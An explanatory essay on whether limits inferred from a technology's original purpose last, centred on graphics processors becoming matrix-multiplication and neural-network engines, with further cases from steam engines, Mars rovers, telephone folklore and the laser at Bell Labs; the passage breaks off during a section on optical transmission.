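# Do capability limits inferred from a system's original purpose hold over time?

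## What it means to infer a limit from a purpose

Engineers, investors and critics often have to judge what a technology can do before anyone has tried it on the task in question. One common method is to reason from its original purpose, meaning the task people designed it for or, if it learns from data, the task they first trained it on. This reasoning produces a claimed limit, a statement from a particular date that the system cannot do something or cannot exceed a stated level. The leading example is the graphics processor, a chip that engineers designed to draw images and that researchers later used for very different arithmetic.

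An older example comes from Howard Aiken, a Harvard physicist and computer pioneer. In 1956, he said that if a machine for solving differential equations and a machine for making out department-store bills shared the same basic logic, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". The economist Nathan Rosenberg recounts this in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996).

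### The inference and its weak step

Written out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. People built the system for task A.
2. They chose its parts, and the arrangement of the parts, to do A well.
3. Task B makes different demands.
4. So the system will do B badly, or never.

The second step is usually true, since design choices that make a system better at one task make it worse at others. PET scanners are good at measuring physiological functions, while CAT and MRI scanners are good at showing anatomy. Someone who expected a PET scanner to show anatomy poorly because its makers had built it for something else would have been right.

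The problem lies in the step from the third line to the fourth. Any claimed limit depends on certain conditions staying unchanged, whether or not its author mentions them. This inference depends on two conditions, that the parts are no more general than the task and that nobody will change the design.

Aiken was wrong about the operations that billing requires. To solve differential equations numerically, a computer stores numbers, adds and multiplies them, compares results and repeats. Billing needs the same operations in a different order. Aiken was already wrong when he spoke, because J. Lyons, a British catering company, had been doing bakery accounts since 1951 on LEO, a computer it had modelled on a scientific machine at Cambridge.

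In the steam engine's case, the design changed. Its eighteenth-century inventors wanted to get water out of flooded mines, and for a long time people regarded the engine only as a pump. It would have been accurate to call the early engine useless for spinning cotton, but successive improvements made the engine fit to drive textile factories and iron mills, and later railways and ships.

In biology, exaptation is the use of a feature for something other than what it was shaped for, as when feathers that first kept an animal warm later helped it to fly. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term in 1982. Drugs are the clearest technical examples because the molecule stays the same. Doctors first prescribed beta-blockers for two heart conditions, arrhythmia and angina. By the 1990s, Rosenberg reports, they were using them for more than 20 conditions, including gastrointestinal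 bleeding and alcoholism. The steam engine is a less clear example because engineers had to rebuild it as its uses changed.

### What a limit can rest on

Others infer limits from a machine's present design rather than from its purpose, as Aiken did. Computers in the late 1940s were machines like ENIAC, which contained 18,000 vacuum tubes. A machine that needs 18,000 tubes to work at once will break down often, and one could predict this without knowing what the machine was for.

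A physical law or a mathematical proof is a firmer basis for a limit than a system's original purpose. Thermodynamics, for example, limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into work. For an engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T<sub>h</sub> and gives it off at T<sub>c</sub>, the share cannot exceed 1 − T<sub>c</sub>/T<sub>h</sub>. With steam at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300 kelvin, the maximum is one third, and no improvement to the valves or pistons can raise it. But the maximum depends on the two temperatures, so running the boiler hotter would raise it without breaking the law.

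The remaining ground for inferring a limit is cost and demand. Concorde flew very well but lost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. According to Rosenberg, supersonic airliners failed to spread for economic rather than technical reasons.

Purpose alone is the weakest of the four grounds, because it is a fact about what the builders wanted. It is evidence about the machine only to the extent that those wants shaped the parts, and in that case one can examine the parts and argue from them directly.

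### Specifications, devices and lineages

People sometimes also read a limit into a specification. A specification is a figure that the builders undertake to reach, so it sets a floor, and a floor says little about the ceiling. NASA's Mars rover Opportunity is the standard illustration. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Mission on Mars Comes to End* (2019), engineers designed it to last 90 Martian days and to travel 1,000 metres. It landed on 24 January 2004, sent its last signal on 10 June 2018, and covered 45 kilometres. A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer than ours, which makes the working life some 5,100 Martian days, or about 57 times the plan. (The laboratory's own figure of 60 times seems to count up to February 2019, when NASA declared the mission over.)

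To be fairly sure that a rover will last 90 days even if several things go badly, engineers have to build one that will usually last much longer. This partly explains why Opportunity outlasted its target. Astronomy's *NASA declares ‘mission complete’ for Opportunity rover* describes the first three months as a warranty period, and a car's warranty isn't a forecast of when the car will stop working. Luck and upkeep also helped. Seasonal winds cleaned dust off the solar panels, as National Geographic noted, and the team on Earth found ways to work around a front wheel that would no longer steer and a flash memory that had failed.

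Opportunity's design did limit it, because the rover ran on sunlight and a planet-wide dust storm blocked that light in 2018. Its twin, Spirit, damaged a wheel, got stuck and could not collect enough light during the next winter. It stopped communicating in 2010, after driving about 8 kilometres. Nobody could have predicted either date from the planned 90-day mission.

Some machines fail before the end of their planned lifetimes. Mars Polar Lander in 1999 and Beagle 2 in 2003 never sent a signal from the surface of Mars. Someone who remembers only Opportunity will conclude that space engineers always promise too little. Opportunity also only kept doing its original task for longer, which is weaker evidence against an inference from purpose than a new task would be.

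A limit on one device or model need not apply to its lineage, the series of designs that descend from it. Nobody could fit Opportunity with a new power source once it was on Mars, but a later design could use a different one. Rosenberg uses this distinction to defend Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, who around 1949 rejected the idea of a large market for computers. If "computer" meant the machines that existed just after the Second World War, Watson was nearly right. He failed to foresee the demand for computers that were far smaller, cheaper, faster and more reliable. Industry routinely makes such improvements. Rosenberg cites surveys over a number of years in which around 80 percent of research and development spending went to existing products.

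The same distinction applies to AI systems. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and a training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between them until the outputs come close to the desired ones. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, in a text. A model is autoregressive if it produces one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for outcomes, such as a correct answer, instead of for matching text. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, to use a long chain of thought. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare systems.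 A language model's original purpose is therefore to predict the next token, but developers usually train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) states, in a passage reproduced in barnoldlaw's *AI Safety* (2026), that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Anyone who infers a limit from the initial training alone is therefore assuming, among other things, that the later training makes no difference to the task in question.

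### Unforeseen uses and false limits

Failing to foresee a use for a technology is a different mistake from declaring that use impossible. Guglielmo Marconi, who invented the radio, expected steamship companies, newspapers and navies to use it for private messages between two points. He did not foresee broadcasting, but Rosenberg does not report him saying that radio could not reach a large audience. When Bell Labs announced the transistor in the summer of 1948, *The New York Times* put the news on an inside page and, by Rosenberg's account, suggested only that the device might improve hearing aids. The newspaper underestimated the transistor's importance, but it was right that a transistor could do this.

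Most of Rosenberg's examples are deliberately of this type. He complains that writers on innovation have focused on the question "Will it work?" and neglected the uncertainty that remains once the answer is yes. His essay is good evidence that people are bad at predicting uses, but much weaker evidence that they misjudge capabilities. Readers can easily mistake it for good evidence of both.

When someone did claim a limit on capability, there are five things that can have happened to it since:

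- It held. No one has exceeded it by the date of judging, as with the thermodynamic bound on engines.
- Redesign lifted it. A later member of the lineage did what the earlier one could not, as when the mine pump became a mill engine.
- A complementary technology lifted it, meaning a separate invention that the system needed. Cheap electricity arrived with the dynamo in the early 1880s, but it could not take over the driving of factory machinery until engineers had developed a suitable electric motor.
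- It was false when stated, like Aiken's.
- A different system bypassed it. Between 1850 and 1880 shipbuilders improved wooden sailing ships so much that crews shrank by two thirds. The ships still depended on the wind, and steamships displaced them anyway.

Some cases are borderline. The transistor could count as a complementary technology, because it began as a separate invention, or as a redesign, because it ended up inside every computer. A sensible test is whether designers could have passed the limit without the outside invention. They probably could not have done so with vacuum tubes, which would make the transistor complementary.

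### Lists of failed predictions

Collections of famous wrong predictions are nearly worthless as evidence that claimed limits do not last, though people cite them for this. Compilers pick predictions that turned out wrong and leave out the warnings that came true, so twenty entries might be twenty out of twenty-five or twenty out of two thousand. Rosenberg acknowledges a similar problem in his own work. He calls his evidence anecdotal, says that he chose many of the most important innovations of the century, and grants that the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail. A sceptic who had predicted failure every time would usually have been right, but compilers would leave out those correct predictions. Better evidence has to come from studies that count whole sets of forecasts, right and wrong.

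Some of the entries may also not be genuine quotations. *Quotes on the Phone*, a typical web collection, has three different texts in which Western Union, the American telegraph company, dismisses Alexander Graham Bell's telephone. They are attributed to minutes from 1876, a memo from 1877 and minutes from about 1880. The two sets of minutes advise against investing in Bell's scheme in almost the same words, though they were supposedly written four years apart. The later date also makes little sense, because an 1879 contract had already divided the business and left telephones to Bell, as Hochfelder (2002) explains in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*.

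There is a longer and ruder version, a committee memo that calls the idea of a telephone in every city idiotic. Wondermark's *True Stuff*, a column on historical curiosities, found no mention of it in newspapers from 1876 to 1900 and no document up to 1950 with the same wording. The memo is usually addressed to Chauncey Depew as president of Western Union, but Depew was a railway lawyer and the president was William Orton. It seems to have first appeared in print in 1968, in an engineering journal. Richard Levine, who published it there, told the researcher Phil Lapsley in 2011 that he had combined two similar versions, one of them well known among engineers around Boston in the late 1950s.

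A real refusal probably lay behind the forgery, or joke. Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's backer, seems to have offered Western Union the patent. Rosenberg states the usual price of $100,000 as fact, but Wondermark traces that figure to a single source, the recollections of Bell's assistant Thomas A. Watson (not the Watson of IBM), who first told his story in 1913, according to Hochfelder. Hubbard's correspondence suggests that talks took place between October 1876 and December 1877, but the letterbooks of Western Union's presidents mention none before February 1878. The motive for the refusal is also uncertain. Wondermark attributes the refusal largely to Orton's hatred of Hubbard, while Hochfelder cites letters showing that the two men were on friendly terms and that Orton once invited Hubbard home to dinner.

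Orton called the telephone a toy, if Depew's 1924 memoir is accurate. But Hubbard himself wrote in January 1878 that he doubted anyone could make a valuable instrument under the 1876 patents, and that the valuable features were in the 1877 patents. Western Union bought rival patents and put Thomas Edison to work on a telephone of its own. Wolff (1976), in the telephone centenary article *Innovation*, judged that what happened "wasn't so ridiculous after all". On this evidence, Orton had a low opinion of one early device, while his company was spending money on its successors.

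## Graphics processors and matrix multiplication

NVIDIA, an American chip designer, launched the GeForce 256 in 1999. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, an article on the company's research site, counts it as the first graphics processor, or GPU. NVIDIA now earns most of its money from descendants of that chip that run neural networks. Running a neural network mostly means multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In 2004, three Stanford researchers found that GPUs multiplied matrices inefficiently, which was true of the chips they tested.

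### The original job

A computer game represents a scene as a mesh of triangles. For each frame, the GPU calculates where the corners of each triangle fall on the screen. It then calculates a colour for each pixel inside the triangle, typically by looking up a stored image of the surface (a texture) and adjusting it for the light. One pixel's colour doesn't depend on its neighbour's, so the chip can work on many pixels at once. Ian Buck, who began experimenting with GPUs at Stanford in 2000, told The Next Platform that the program for each pixel then had only four or perhaps eight instructions, but the chip ran it on a million pixels sixty times a second.

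*Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) compares GPUs with CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run most of a computer's software, from the standpoint of Intel, which makes CPUs. A CPU has to finish a single task quickly, so its designers devote much of the chip's area and power to circuits that predict which way a program will branch and that start on later instructions early. GPU designers can leave most of this out and fit in more arithmetic units. If one pixel has to wait for data from memory, the GPU switches to another, and the delay does no harm as long as the whole frame is ready on time.

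Graphics also does not need very precise arithmetic. A typical screen shows 256 levels each of red, green and blue, so an error in the fifth decimal place is invisible. Single precision, which stores a number in 32 bits and keeps about seven significant digits, is more than enough. Many scientific simulations need double precision, which uses 64 bits and keeps about sixteen digits, because rounding errors build up over billions of steps. NVIDIA's timeline of its chips lists double precision as a new feature in 2008 (NVIDIA, 2008).

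All this suggests that a GPU would be good at many identical, independent, low-precision calculations and bad at long chains of steps that depend on one another. Matrix multiplication looks like the first kind of work.

### The Stanford measurements

To get one entry of the product of two matrices, one takes a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplies their entries in pairs and adds up the results:

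C<sub>ij</sub> = A<sub>i1</sub>B<sub>1j</sub> + A<sub>i2</sub>B<sub>2j</sub> + … + A<sub>in</sub>B<sub>nj</sub>

Multiplying two 1024 by 1024 matrices takes about 2.1 billion multiplications and additions. The matrices hold only about 2.1 million numbers, but each number contributes to 1,024 entries of the result, and this heavy reuse turned out to be the difficulty.

Fatahalian, Sugerman and Hanrahan (2004), in *Understanding the Efficiency of GPU Algorithms for Matrix-Matrix Multiplication*, compared four GPUs with a 3 GHz Intel Pentium 4 CPU running a well-tuned program. The GPUs were NVIDIA's GeForce FX 5900 Ultra and prerelease GeForce 6800, and ATI's Radeon 9800XT and prerelease Radeon X800XT. On 1024 by 1024 matrices, the GPUs used at most 17 to 19 percent of their arithmetic capacity, while the Pentium used 65 percent. The researchers called the result surprising. They considered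 their GPU programs close to the best possible, so they did not think better programming would close the gap.

These percentages measure how much of each processor's capacity was used, not how fast it ran. A GPU using 17 percent of its capacity matches a CPU using 65 percent if the GPU's total capacity is about four times as large. The finding that most of the GPU's arithmetic units were idle is therefore compatible with the GPU finishing first.

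The reason was the slow path between the arithmetic units and the nearest cache, a small store on the chip that holds recently used data. The chip could do about 8 operations in the time it took to fetch one number from this cache. A program therefore had to do about 8 operations on each number it fetched to keep all the units busy.

The multipass program, which built up the product over many rounds of drawing, fell far short of this. In each round, for every four entries of the result, it fetched 16 numbers from one matrix, 4 from the other and the 4 running totals from the round before, which makes 24. With these it did 16 multiplications and 16 additions, which makes 32 operations. That gives:

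- operations per number fetched: 32 / 24 ≈ 1.3
- share of capacity in use: 1.3 / 8 ≈ 17 percent

This is very close to what the researchers measured. The requirement of 8 is a round figure, which may be why the best result was 19. With the same program, a path six times as wide would have kept every unit busy.

The chip did so few operations per number fetched because it had to fetch the same numbers repeatedly, since the program for one pixel couldn't pass a number to the program for the next. The mathematics of the task didn't require this. A chip that could fetch each input once and keep it until it was no longer needed would do about 1,000 operations per number.

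Fatahalian and colleagues said the path was narrow because the makers had optimised the hardware for graphics. A pixel program usually does a good deal of arithmetic on each texture value it looks up, so games would have gained little from a wider path. They based the limit itself on the hardware's design at the time, and used its original purpose only to explain a feature they had already measured.

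They also wrote that efficiency would stay low "so long as" the path to nearby memory stayed narrow. In their abstract, they gave the same warning, for the same reason, about any computation that reuses its inputs heavily. A reader in 2004 who wanted to know whether the limit would last could therefore watch whether that memory path widened.

### Removing the narrow path

All three researchers were already helping to create an alternative, Brook, a programming language developed at Stanford for running general calculations on GPUs. Before Brook, anyone who wanted a GPU to multiply matrices had to set the job up as a graphics task and, as The Next Platform describes it, get the chip to draw a triangle whose colours were the answer. Brook instead drew on stream processing, in which the programmer organises a calculation as streams of data that pass through small programs, so that intermediate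 results can stay close to the arithmetic units. Dally and Hanrahan credit government-funded academic work on stream processing and related subjects with leading directly to GPU computing. Both men took part in that work, so they are not neutral, but Buck's later career supports their account. He moved from Stanford to NVIDIA in 2004 and worked there on Brook's successor, CUDA, a system for writing general programs for NVIDIA's GPUs.

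NVIDIA announced CUDA in November 2006, together with a chip called the G80. Earlier GPUs had separate processors for triangle corners and for pixels. KubeDojo's *Chapter 42*, a history of CUDA, records that the G80 had one kind for both, and that the first card to use it, the GeForce 8800 GTX, had 128 of them. Shared memory was the more important addition for matrix multiplication. Each group of eight processors got 16 kilobytes of fast storage that all the programs running on the group could read and write, so a number fetched by one program was now available to the others.

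Suppose that such a group copies a block of b × b numbers from each matrix into its shared memory. Multiplying the two blocks takes 2b³ operations, and fetching them means moving 2b² numbers, so the group does b operations for every number it fetches. The 8800 GTX could do about 346 billion operations a second and could fetch about 21.6 billion single-precision numbers a second from its main memory, so it needed 16 operations per number to stay busy. Blocks of 16 by 16 provide this, and two of them fill only 2 of the 16 kilobytes. (The 2004 requirement of 8 applied to the nearest cache and this one applies to main memory, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

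Shared memory solved only part of the problem, because the processors still had to read from it for each multiplication. Volkov and Demmel (2008), in *Benchmarking GPUs to tune dense linear algebra*, got further by keeping blocks of data in registers, the tiny stores right beside the arithmetic units. They set aside NVIDIA's programming guidelines and treated the GPU as a set of vector processors, an older type of machine that applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Their multiplication routine ran up to 60 percent faster than NVIDIA's and, in their words, "approaches the peak of hardware capabilities". NVIDIA's own programmers were still well short of what the hardware could do two years after it had changed.

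Volkov and Demmel seem to have used "peak" to mean the rate that the chip's instructions allowed in practice, which for single precision was below the theoretical rate. *A Note on Auto-tuning GEMM for GPUs* (Li, Dongarra and Tomov, 2009) put the best results of the time on NVIDIA's GTX280 at 375 billion operations a second in single precision and 75 billion in double. The chip could in theory do about 620 billion and 78 billion, so the best programs used about 60 percent of its single-precision capacity and 96 percent of its double-precision capacity. The single-precision share was still more than three times the 2004 share and close to the Pentium's.

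The new chips were also rapidly getting faster. An early abstract on Volkov and Demmel's conference page gives about 300 billion operations a second for a related calculation on two 8-series GPUs, and the published abstract gives about 540 billion on two "recent" GPUs.

By then people outside computer science had started to use CUDA. Garland, Le Grand and colleagues (2008), who included people from a maker of medical scanners and from the oil company Hess, surveyed what developers had done with it in the year after its release. Its use for neural networks came slightly later. A layer of a neural network multiplies a matrix of connection strengths by a matrix of inputs, with one column for each example. This is the same calculation the Stanford group had timed, and it also works well with low-precision numbers. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng, also at Stanford, reported training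 one type of network up to 70 times faster on a GPU than on a dual-core CPU.

A 2012 result persuaded most of the field. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, on two GeForce GTX 580 cards, which NVIDIA sold to gamers. The network did not fit in one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split it across the two. Training took five to six days. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet image-recognition competition. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

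This is partly a case of exaptation. Nobody had altered the GTX 580 for neural networks, just as nobody had altered beta-blockers for the new uses doctors found for them. But NVIDIA had been altering its GPUs for general calculation since at least 2006, and without those changes the cards would have been much harder to use.

After AlexNet, NVIDIA began to redesign its chips for neural networks as well as graphics. In 2017 it introduced matrix units called Tensor Cores. Each one multiplies two 4 by 4 matrices and adds the result to a third in a single step, doing 128 operations on 48 numbers. The Stanford program of 2004 had used pixel instructions to multiply a 4 by 4 block by a single column of four. A Tensor Core does a larger version of this multiplication directly in hardware, with twice as many operations for each number. Such chips now mainly run transformers, the type of neural network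 behind current language models, and transformers also consist largely of matrix multiplications.

### Intel's doubts

Pat Gelsinger, then co-head of Intel's Digital Enterprise Group, made the best-known prediction against GPU computing. In the summer of 2008 he told the magazine Custom PC that systems like CUDA would be "interesting footnotes in the history of computing annals", as quoted in Engadget's *Intel exec says NVIDIA's CUDA will be a "footnote" in history*. De Maesschalck (2008), in *Intel*, adds that he was answering questions at the company's 40th birthday party. Gelsinger did not base his argument on graphics, although the remark is now used as an example of someone failing to see that a graphics chip could do anything else.

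His reason was the effort of learning to program the hardware. According to TechPowerUp's *Intel Downplays the Growing Popularity of NVIDIA CUDA* (2008), he accepted that new designs could promise a tenfold or twentyfold gain in performance, but said programmers first had to learn a new programming model. In his experience, this obstacle had always been "insurmountable as long as the general purpose computing models evolve into the future". His example was the Cell processor in Sony's PlayStation 3, which application programmers still struggled to use years after its introduction. He therefore based his claimed limit on programming effort and demand, and he too stated a condition, that ordinary processors would keep improving.

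Buck had come to nearly the same view of programmers. He told The Next Platform that nobody in any of the industries he talked to wanted to learn a new language, even if keeping the old one meant giving up performance. His team therefore made CUDA a very small extension of C, which many programmers already knew. They also set up a second team to write libraries of finished routines that programmers could call without knowing how they worked. A scientist who needed a matrix product could use Volkov and Demmel's ideas without knowing what registers were. Gelsinger was right that programming was an obstacle, but he wrongly assumed that it could not be made easier.

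His condition about general-purpose processors was also weakening. By 2008, CPU makers could no longer raise clock speeds much without overheating the chip, so they were adding cores instead. Programmers had to divide their work into parallel parts to benefit from the extra cores, and this was much of what made CUDA hard. A commenter on the TechPowerUp report made a similar point against Gelsinger's own alternative, Larrabee, a planned graphics chip with many PC-style cores. Intel expected programmers to find Larrabee easy because the instructions were familiar, but the commenter objected that they would still have to cope with massive parallelism. Larrabee never went on sale as a graphics card. By mid-2010 Intel had turned it into a project for scientific computing, as HotHardware's *Intel, NVIDIA Slug It Out Over CPU vs GPU Performance* reported.

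Gelsinger has since credited Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive at the time, with sticking to the approach, and has said things might have gone differently if Intel had persisted with Larrabee. In the same remarks, which TechPowerUp quotes, he called GPUs 10,000 times too expensive for what the industry wants to do with inference, which means running AI models after training. It is too early to judge this new claim about cost.

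In 2010, Lee and colleagues at Intel raised a different doubt, about published speed-ups of 10 to 1,000 times for GPUs over CPUs. They suspected that many of these studies had compared carefully tuned GPU programs with poorly tuned CPU programs, so they tuned both versions of 14 calculations, including matrix multiplication, option pricing, sorting, collision detection for games and database index search. On average, the GTX280 was 2.5 times as fast as Intel's four-core Core i7 960. Its largest advantage was about 14 times, according to bit-tech's *GPUs 'only' 14 times faster than CPUs* (2010).

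NVIDIA publicised the paper because its rival Intel had confirmed that NVIDIA's GPU was faster. Computerworld's *Battle lines drawn over parallel processing* pointed out that the GTX280 was already an older card, while an Intel spokesman complained that NVIDIA had taken a small part of the paper out of context. Lee and colleagues had an obvious interest in the answer, but outsiders reached a similar one. Feldman (2010), in *GPU Computing II*, drew attention to a study by Richard Vuduc and four colleagues at Georgia Tech, who compared the two types of chip on three scientific calculations. They found that, with comparable effort on both sides, two quad-core CPUs could roughly match one or two GPUs.

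The correction was probably needed, and it is a reason to be wary of figures such as Raina's factor of 70, but it did not set a limit on the GPU's advantage. On paper the GTX280 could do about six times as many single-precision operations a second as the Core i7, so an average advantage of 2.5 shows that the GPU used a smaller share of its capacity. Lee and colleagues attributed this to shortcomings such as its lack of large caches, and recommended hardware changes to address them. The 2.5 figure would have been a lasting limit only if neither chip changed and the 14 calculations remained a fair sample of what people wanted to compute. Neural networks made that sample unrepresentative, because they consist mostly of the kind of work that suits a GPU best.

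### Demand in 2026

NVIDIA's data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion of the company's $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93 percent, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). In the previous quarter, it brought in $89.0 billion of $96.2 billion (NVIDIA, 2026). The company's total revenue for these two quarters was almost as much as the $215.9 billion it reported for the whole of its fiscal year 2026.

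The data-centre figure includes networking equipment and CPUs, so it overstates the share of GPUs. The company's Graphics segment also grew, with sales of $9.8 billion in the October quarter, 62 percent more than a year earlier. It is a small part of the total only because the rest has grown so much. Revenue measures what customers will pay for, so it is good evidence against Gelsinger's prediction but weak evidence of how efficiently the chips work.

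### What GPUs still do poorly

The oldest limit on GPUs has held. If a fraction s of a program's running time consists of steps that must follow one another, then N processors can speed the program up by a factor of at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Under Amdahl's law, the serial part of a program limits how much faster parallel processors can make it. Lee and colleagues cited this law in 2010 as the ultimate limit on what a GPU can gain. If 5 percent of the work is serial, adding processors can never make the program more than 20 times faster. Redesigning the parallel part cannot raise that limit, but a programmer may find another method with a smaller serial part.

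Branching is a related weakness. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads, which are separate copies of a program, in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction at the same time. When half the threads in a group take one branch of the program and half take another, the hardware runs the branches one after the other, and half of the units are idle each time. In the worst case, all 32 threads take different branches, and the group uses about 3 percent of its capacity.

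Designers have dealt with both problems by pairing the GPU with a CPU. Volkov and Demmel already divided their calculations between the two. Titan, the Oak Ridge supercomputer that became the fastest in the world in 2012, had 18,688 GPUs and as many CPUs, according to The Next Platform. Kundu's *Nvidia showcases Vera Rubin AI "Superchip" with 88 CPU cores* describes NVIDIA's current design, Vera Rubin, which combines two Rubin GPUs with an 88-core CPU. The company expects its CPU revenue to more than double in its next fiscal year. In terms of the outcomes set out earlier, a different system bypassed the limit on serial work, but the GPU itself still has it.

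The 2004 argument about idle units also still applies, but to other tasks. AMD, which bought ATI in 2006, plans to release the MI430X, a GPU for scientific computing, in 2027. Clubic's *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* (2026) gives its expected performance as 288 trillion double-precision operations a second and its memory bandwidth as 23.3 trillion bytes a second. A double-precision number takes up 8 bytes, so the chip will be able to fetch about 2.9 trillion numbers a second and will need to do about 99 operations on each to keep its arithmetic units in use.

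Matrix multiplication can meet that requirement with large enough blocks, but many simulations can't, because they multiply a vector by a sparse matrix, one that consists mostly of zeros. Each non-zero entry is used for one multiplication and one addition, and is not used again. Because that is two operations and the requirement is 99, such a program can use only about 2 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity if its matrix is too large for the caches, far below the 17 percent that disappointed the Stanford group.

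NVIDIA's engineers are working on the same imbalance. In November 2026 the company announced Rubin HPC, a GPU for science with more than 50,000 processors and special circuits for fetching sparse data. It expects to deliver the GPU in 2028 and promises to scale "data movement and compute together rather than increasing compute alone" (quoted in *NVIDIA Announces Rubin HPC GPU At SC26*, 2026). No one outside the company has been able to test this yet.

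### Double precision and graphics in AI chips

Neural networks work well with low-precision numbers, so designers who build chips for them have a reason to give up double precision. Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* (2026) lists the figures for several generations of data-centre GPUs in teraflops (trillions of operations a second). The figures for Rubin and AMD's chip are preliminary and come from the makers.

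| GPU | Double precision, native | Double precision, matrix multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 9.7 | 19.5 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 34 | 67 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 37 | 37 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 200 (emulated) |
| AMD MI430X | 288 | no separate figure |

The B300, which NVIDIA optimised for AI, has almost none of the double-precision capacity of its sibling, the B200. Rubin restores most of that capacity but still has slightly less than the H100, a chip two generations older. Over the same period, low-precision capacity has grown greatly. Kundu gives 100,000 teraflops for a board with two Rubin GPUs calculating with 4-bit numbers. Each GPU can therefore do about 1,500 times as many operations at 4 bits as it can natively at 64.

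To reach the emulated figure of 200 teraflops, the GPU splits each long number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces on its matrix units and combines the results. This works for matrix multiplication, but Clubic notes that it cannot replace native double precision in every scientific use. NVIDIA (2026) nonetheless markets Vera Rubin to supercomputing centres and advertises 5 petaflops (5,000 teraflops) of native double precision from a system of up to 144 GPUs. That is about 35 teraflops per GPU, which matches the table.

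Whether Rubin HPC will restore the balance is unclear. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) notes that NVIDIA did not say how much native double precision the chip will have, while AMD and Intel were advertising theirs at the same conference. Clubic reports that Dan Ernst, who is responsible for supercomputing at NVIDIA, has spoken of native double-precision matrix units for such hardware. AMD already has customers, including Oak Ridge, which has chosen the MI430X for the successor to its Frontier supercomputer.

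There is less evidence on the loss of graphics capacity, since hardly anyone tests data-centre chips on games. TechRadar's *Nvidia finally reveals new Rubin GPU with almost 3X more CUDA cores* (2026) says that NVIDIA does not intend Rubin HPC for games or ordinary desktop graphics, which leaves open what the chip could do. NVIDIA's 2022 technical description of the H100 is more informative. In the main version, only two of the 66 processor clusters can run the programs that draw triangles and colour pixels.

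## The laser and the telephone network

The laser grew out of a tool for studying molecules. By 1953, Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, had built the maser, in which molecules in a high-energy state amplify a passing microwave by giving up energy to it. In the Academy of Achievement interview *Charles H. Townes, Ph.D*, he said he could see possible uses in communications and radar, but what excited him was the chance to study molecules, atoms and solids with shorter waves. In 1958, he and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, published a design for a maser that would amplify light. They called it an optical maser, and it later became known as the laser.

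### The patent department's refusal

Bell Labs' patent department at first refused to patent the laser. Townes recalled in 1968, in a passage Rosenberg quotes, that the department thought the invention had little bearing on the company's interests because "optical waves had never been of any importance to communications".

The lawyers were right about the past. Alexander Graham Bell had sent speech along a beam of sunlight in 1880, but telephone companies had made little use of it. The lawyers wrongly judged a new device by what the company had done so far. They had no measurements to go on, since nobody built a working laser until 1960. They overlooked a use for the laser but did not state a false limit, because they never claimed that light couldn't carry a call.

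The lawyers also changed their minds quickly. Bell Labs applied for a patent in 1958, and Townes and Schawlow received it in March 1960, according to PatentYogi. EE World Online's *Today in engineering history the laser is patented* gives its title as "masers and maser communication system", which includes communication, the use the lawyers had dismissed. The story of their initial refusal comes from Townes, and versions of it differ. In a 2009 talk, he said his employer had seen no use for the invention and had told him he could have the patent. USC Viterbi (2009) reports this version as being about the maser, which he had built at Columbia.

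The researchers at Bell Labs disagreed with the lawyers about the laser. In *Bell Labs and the ruby laser*, Nelson, Collins and Kaiser (2010) write that interest in the laser there was driven "from the start" by the idea that a light beam could carry far more information than existing systems. All three worked on Bell Labs' first ruby laser in 1960, shortly after Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories had announced his. That autumn, they and their colleagues sent its beam 25 miles across New Jersey and detected the pulses in full daylight from the top of a radar tower. The company made this the centrepiece of a press conference on 5 October 1960. Only one department had failed to see the point of the laser, though readers who know only the patent story could easily conclude that the whole telephone company had.

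The Lenkurt Demodulator (1961), a technical bulletin for communications engineers, did state a limit on capability. It called the ammonia maser unsuitable for carrying communications because its bandwidth was only about that of a single voice channel. This claim was correct, but it was based on the design of that one device and didn't apply to the laser, a later device in the same lineage.

### Getting the light from one town to another

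The attraction of light was its high frequency. Red light oscillates about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> times a second, while microwave links of the time worked at around 3 × 10<sup>9</sup>. A carrier with a higher frequency leaves room for a wider band of signals, so light could in principle carry about 100,000 times as much. Charles Kao, an engineer at Standard Telecommunication Laboratories (STL) in England, gives the same factor in his Nobel lecture, Kao (2009), in *Sand from Centuries Past*. (The lecture prints a frequency of 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> for light, but that would be ultraviolet, and the factor would then be a million.)

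The laser lacked a medium to carry its light. The 25-mile demonstration had used open air, which is unsuitable for a network that has to work in fog and go round corners. Even in clear weather, shifting air moved the beam. When Kao's team aimed a laser at a distant spot in 1963, the light wandered by several times its own width. They then tried a row of lenses to refocus the beam every 100 metres, but it strayed outside the lenses even on still nights.

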